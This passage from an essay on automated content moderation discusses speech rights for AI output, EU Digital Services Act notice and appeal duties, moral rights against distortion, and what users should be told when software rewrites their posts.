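The parties agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no higher court will review that ruling. The next test may be a suit claiming that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

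Commentators disagree about whether AI output is speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that it is, and that the alternative is to let the government decide what answers an AI may give. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* sides with researchers who think a language model has no communicative intent and so produces no speech.

A chatbot's lack of intent doesn't seem like enough reason to deny its output legal protection. A person who reads a chatbot's account of an election has an interest in the government not interfering with it, whether or not the model meant anything by it. Judge Conway's ruling on users' rights is compatible with this view. That interest doesn't mean a company should escape responsibility when its product hurts someone, just as a newspaper doesn't escape responsibility when it prints a libel.

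Developers may also find it hard to claim both kinds of protection, because a company that calls an answer its own expression cannot easily say that somebody else provided it. In 2024, a federal appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok. It treated the recommendation algorithm as TikTok's own expression and denied the company immunity over a dangerous video shown to a child. Quinn Emanuel notes that a New York appeals court has since rejected that approach, so the law on ranking and recommending posts is also unsettled.

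This would matter a great deal if a government ordered a developer to correct its own model, but it doesn't affect whether the developer may do so voluntarily.

### What Europe requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act mostly covers how a service treats the people whose posts it restricts. It contains little about who wrote an edited sentence.

A service has to explain its restrictions in plain language in its terms, including any use of algorithms to enforce them. It must apply them in a proportionate way, with regard to users' fundamental rights. When it removes, blocks or demotes a post as illegal or against its terms, it must normally send the author a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement has to include:

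- what the service did, and where relevant for how long and in which countries
- the facts and the law or rule it relied on
- whether software found the post or took the decision
- how the author can challenge it

Platforms other than small businesses must also accept complaints, free of charge, for at least six months. Software may make the first decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. An author who is still unhappy can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose rulings don't bind the platform.

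The duty to give reasons covers reduced visibility as well as removal. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against X, which had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find after he shared a post about a proposed EU law on child abuse material. X's replies to him were too vague to count as a proper statement of reasons.

A complaint form may be of little use if people cannot explain why a decision was wrong. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Digital Services Act because people who appealed could not add explanations or evidence. Appeals over a joke, a quotation or a reclaimed slur often depend entirely on an explanation. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other failures, including a misleading verification badge.

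Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database, which records whether each decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. These entries can show how often platforms automate decisions, but not how often the automated decisions are wrong.

### Is a rewrite a restriction?

The Act names removal, blocking and demotion, but not rewriting. A platform could argue that it hasn't restricted Rosa's review, because the review is still up, in its usual place, with its usual number of readers. The database's list of restrictions includes demoting and labelling a post, but a rewrite would presumably have to go under "other".

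The better reading is that a rewrite counts as a restriction if readers can no longer see the original. The law covers "any restrictions of the visibility" of specific information, and the information Rosa provided is no longer visible. It would be strange if a site owed her an explanation for deleting her review but not for replacing it with a false one.

That reading leaves a gap, though, because the duty to give reasons applies when the service thinks a post is illegal or against its terms. A platform that rewrites posts just to make them livelier, or sharpens a video as YouTube did, isn't accusing the author of anything and may not have to give a statement of reasons. It would still have to consider its liability, because the Act's exemption for hosts covers information that users provide, and a platform that writes its own version has a weak claim to that exemption.

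### The right to object to distortion

Copyright law in many countries also gives authors a moral right to object to certain changes to their work. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, covers distortions and other changes that would harm an author's honour or reputation. The man who objected on copyright grounds to having the vowels removed from his text therefore had an arguable point.

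Rosa would have some difficulty using this right. Her review may be too short or too ordinary to count as a work. She would also need to show harm to her reputation, which is easier if the edit introduced a false accusation than if it removed a swear word. Some countries let authors waive the right, and a platform can put a waiver in its terms.

British law has a more direct remedy, a right not to have work falsely attributed to you. In a case close to Rosa's, the singer Dorothy Squires used an earlier version of this right against the *News of the World*, which had printed a first-person article under her name in words she hadn't written.

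The United States gives moral rights only to some visual artists, but its courts have occasionally provided similar protection on other legal grounds. In 1976 the comedy group Monty Python won an order against the broadcaster ABC, which had cut 24 minutes from a 90-minute programme. The judges thought it likely that ABC was presenting a mutilated version as the group's own work.

### Two efforts to set standards

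Campaigners have concentrated on mistaken removals. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, York and McSherry (2026) make eight recommendations in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. Companies should use automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and should disclose when they use it. They should audit their systems and outside suppliers for bias, and publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights. People should be able to appeal and supply context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. Lawmakers should avoid requiring automated moderation or dictating designs that favour particular opinions.

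EFF supports this by citing a leaked Meta figure that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, not that Meta deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. Either way, the figure is a good reason to audit each language separately.

The recommendation on appeals is the most useful one here, and it goes further than the European rule, which only requires staff to supervise. The demand that software never replace moderators is harder to accept for obvious spam, where a person adds little. EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, standards from civil society groups that seem more workable because they allow automated removal when a company has "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy.

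The ECNL (2025), a European civil society group, adds that companies should involve the people these systems affect, which might reveal problems that appeal forms would not. The survey on misgendering did this on a small scale.

Meta's Oversight Board has started work on language models specifically. When Meta announced its new systems in March 2026, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They also worried about models deciding what speech stays up "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core", and asked Meta to publish its test results.

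On 1 October the Oversight Board opened an inquiry that is meant to produce guidance for the whole industry (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). The Board asked for comments on six topics, including when a person should review a case, how to tell users about automated decisions, and how to test the systems. CyberWell (2026), a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, replied with examples of coded hatred, such as the use of a juice-box emoji to mean Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

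The inquiry has so far produced questions and comments but no findings, and none of its six questions is about rewriting. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system, which should make its report better informed than most but harder for outsiders to check.

### What should a notice contain?

A notice saying only "We edited your comment to meet our guidelines" would not help Rosa much, because she might assume that the site had removed a swear word and never look again. A useful notice would show that the software had changed "fucking robbed me" to "stole $600 from me", name the rule against swearing, and let her restore, reword or withdraw the review. She would probably spot the change in meaning in seconds.

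Other interventions need different details.

| Intervention | What the author needs to know | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Flag for a moderator | Nothing yet, unless the post is waiting unseen | Nothing |
| Label | Its wording, the evidence and how to dispute it | Who made the judgement and why |
| Hide | The rule, and who can still open the post | That something is there, what kind of problem it has and how to open it |
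| Downrank | That fewer people will see it, why and for how long | The general policy |
| Remove | The text, the rule, whether software decided and how to appeal | That a post is missing, if replies refer to it |
| Redact | The exact words removed | Where the gap is |
| Rewrite | Both versions, the rule and how to undo the change | That software changed the wording, how, and where the original is |
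| Withhold or change model output | Not applicable | What kind of information is missing and why |

Readers in general shouldn't get a link to an original that contains a threat or someone's address. Spammers are a reasonable exception to giving authors a detailed explanation, since the details would mostly help them get past the filter next time. The Digital Services Act exempts deceptive bulk advertising from its requirement to give reasons for much the same reason.

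Notices also let a company find out how well its software works. Suppose two tools each make 1,000 mistakes. The first notifies the writers, 200 of them appeal, and the site reverses 150 decisions. The second rewrites text without notice, so nobody appeals. A company that judged its tools by successful appeals would wrongly conclude that the second made no mistakes.

An appeal against a rewrite has to repair more than an appeal against removal. The site can reverse a wrongful removal by putting Rosa's review back, a few days late. But if it rewrote her review to call Hale a thief and showed that version for a few days, restoring her wording won't reach the customers who have already gone elsewhere. The site would also have to publish a correction, notify anyone who replied to the false version, and tell Hale that the accusation never came from Rosa.
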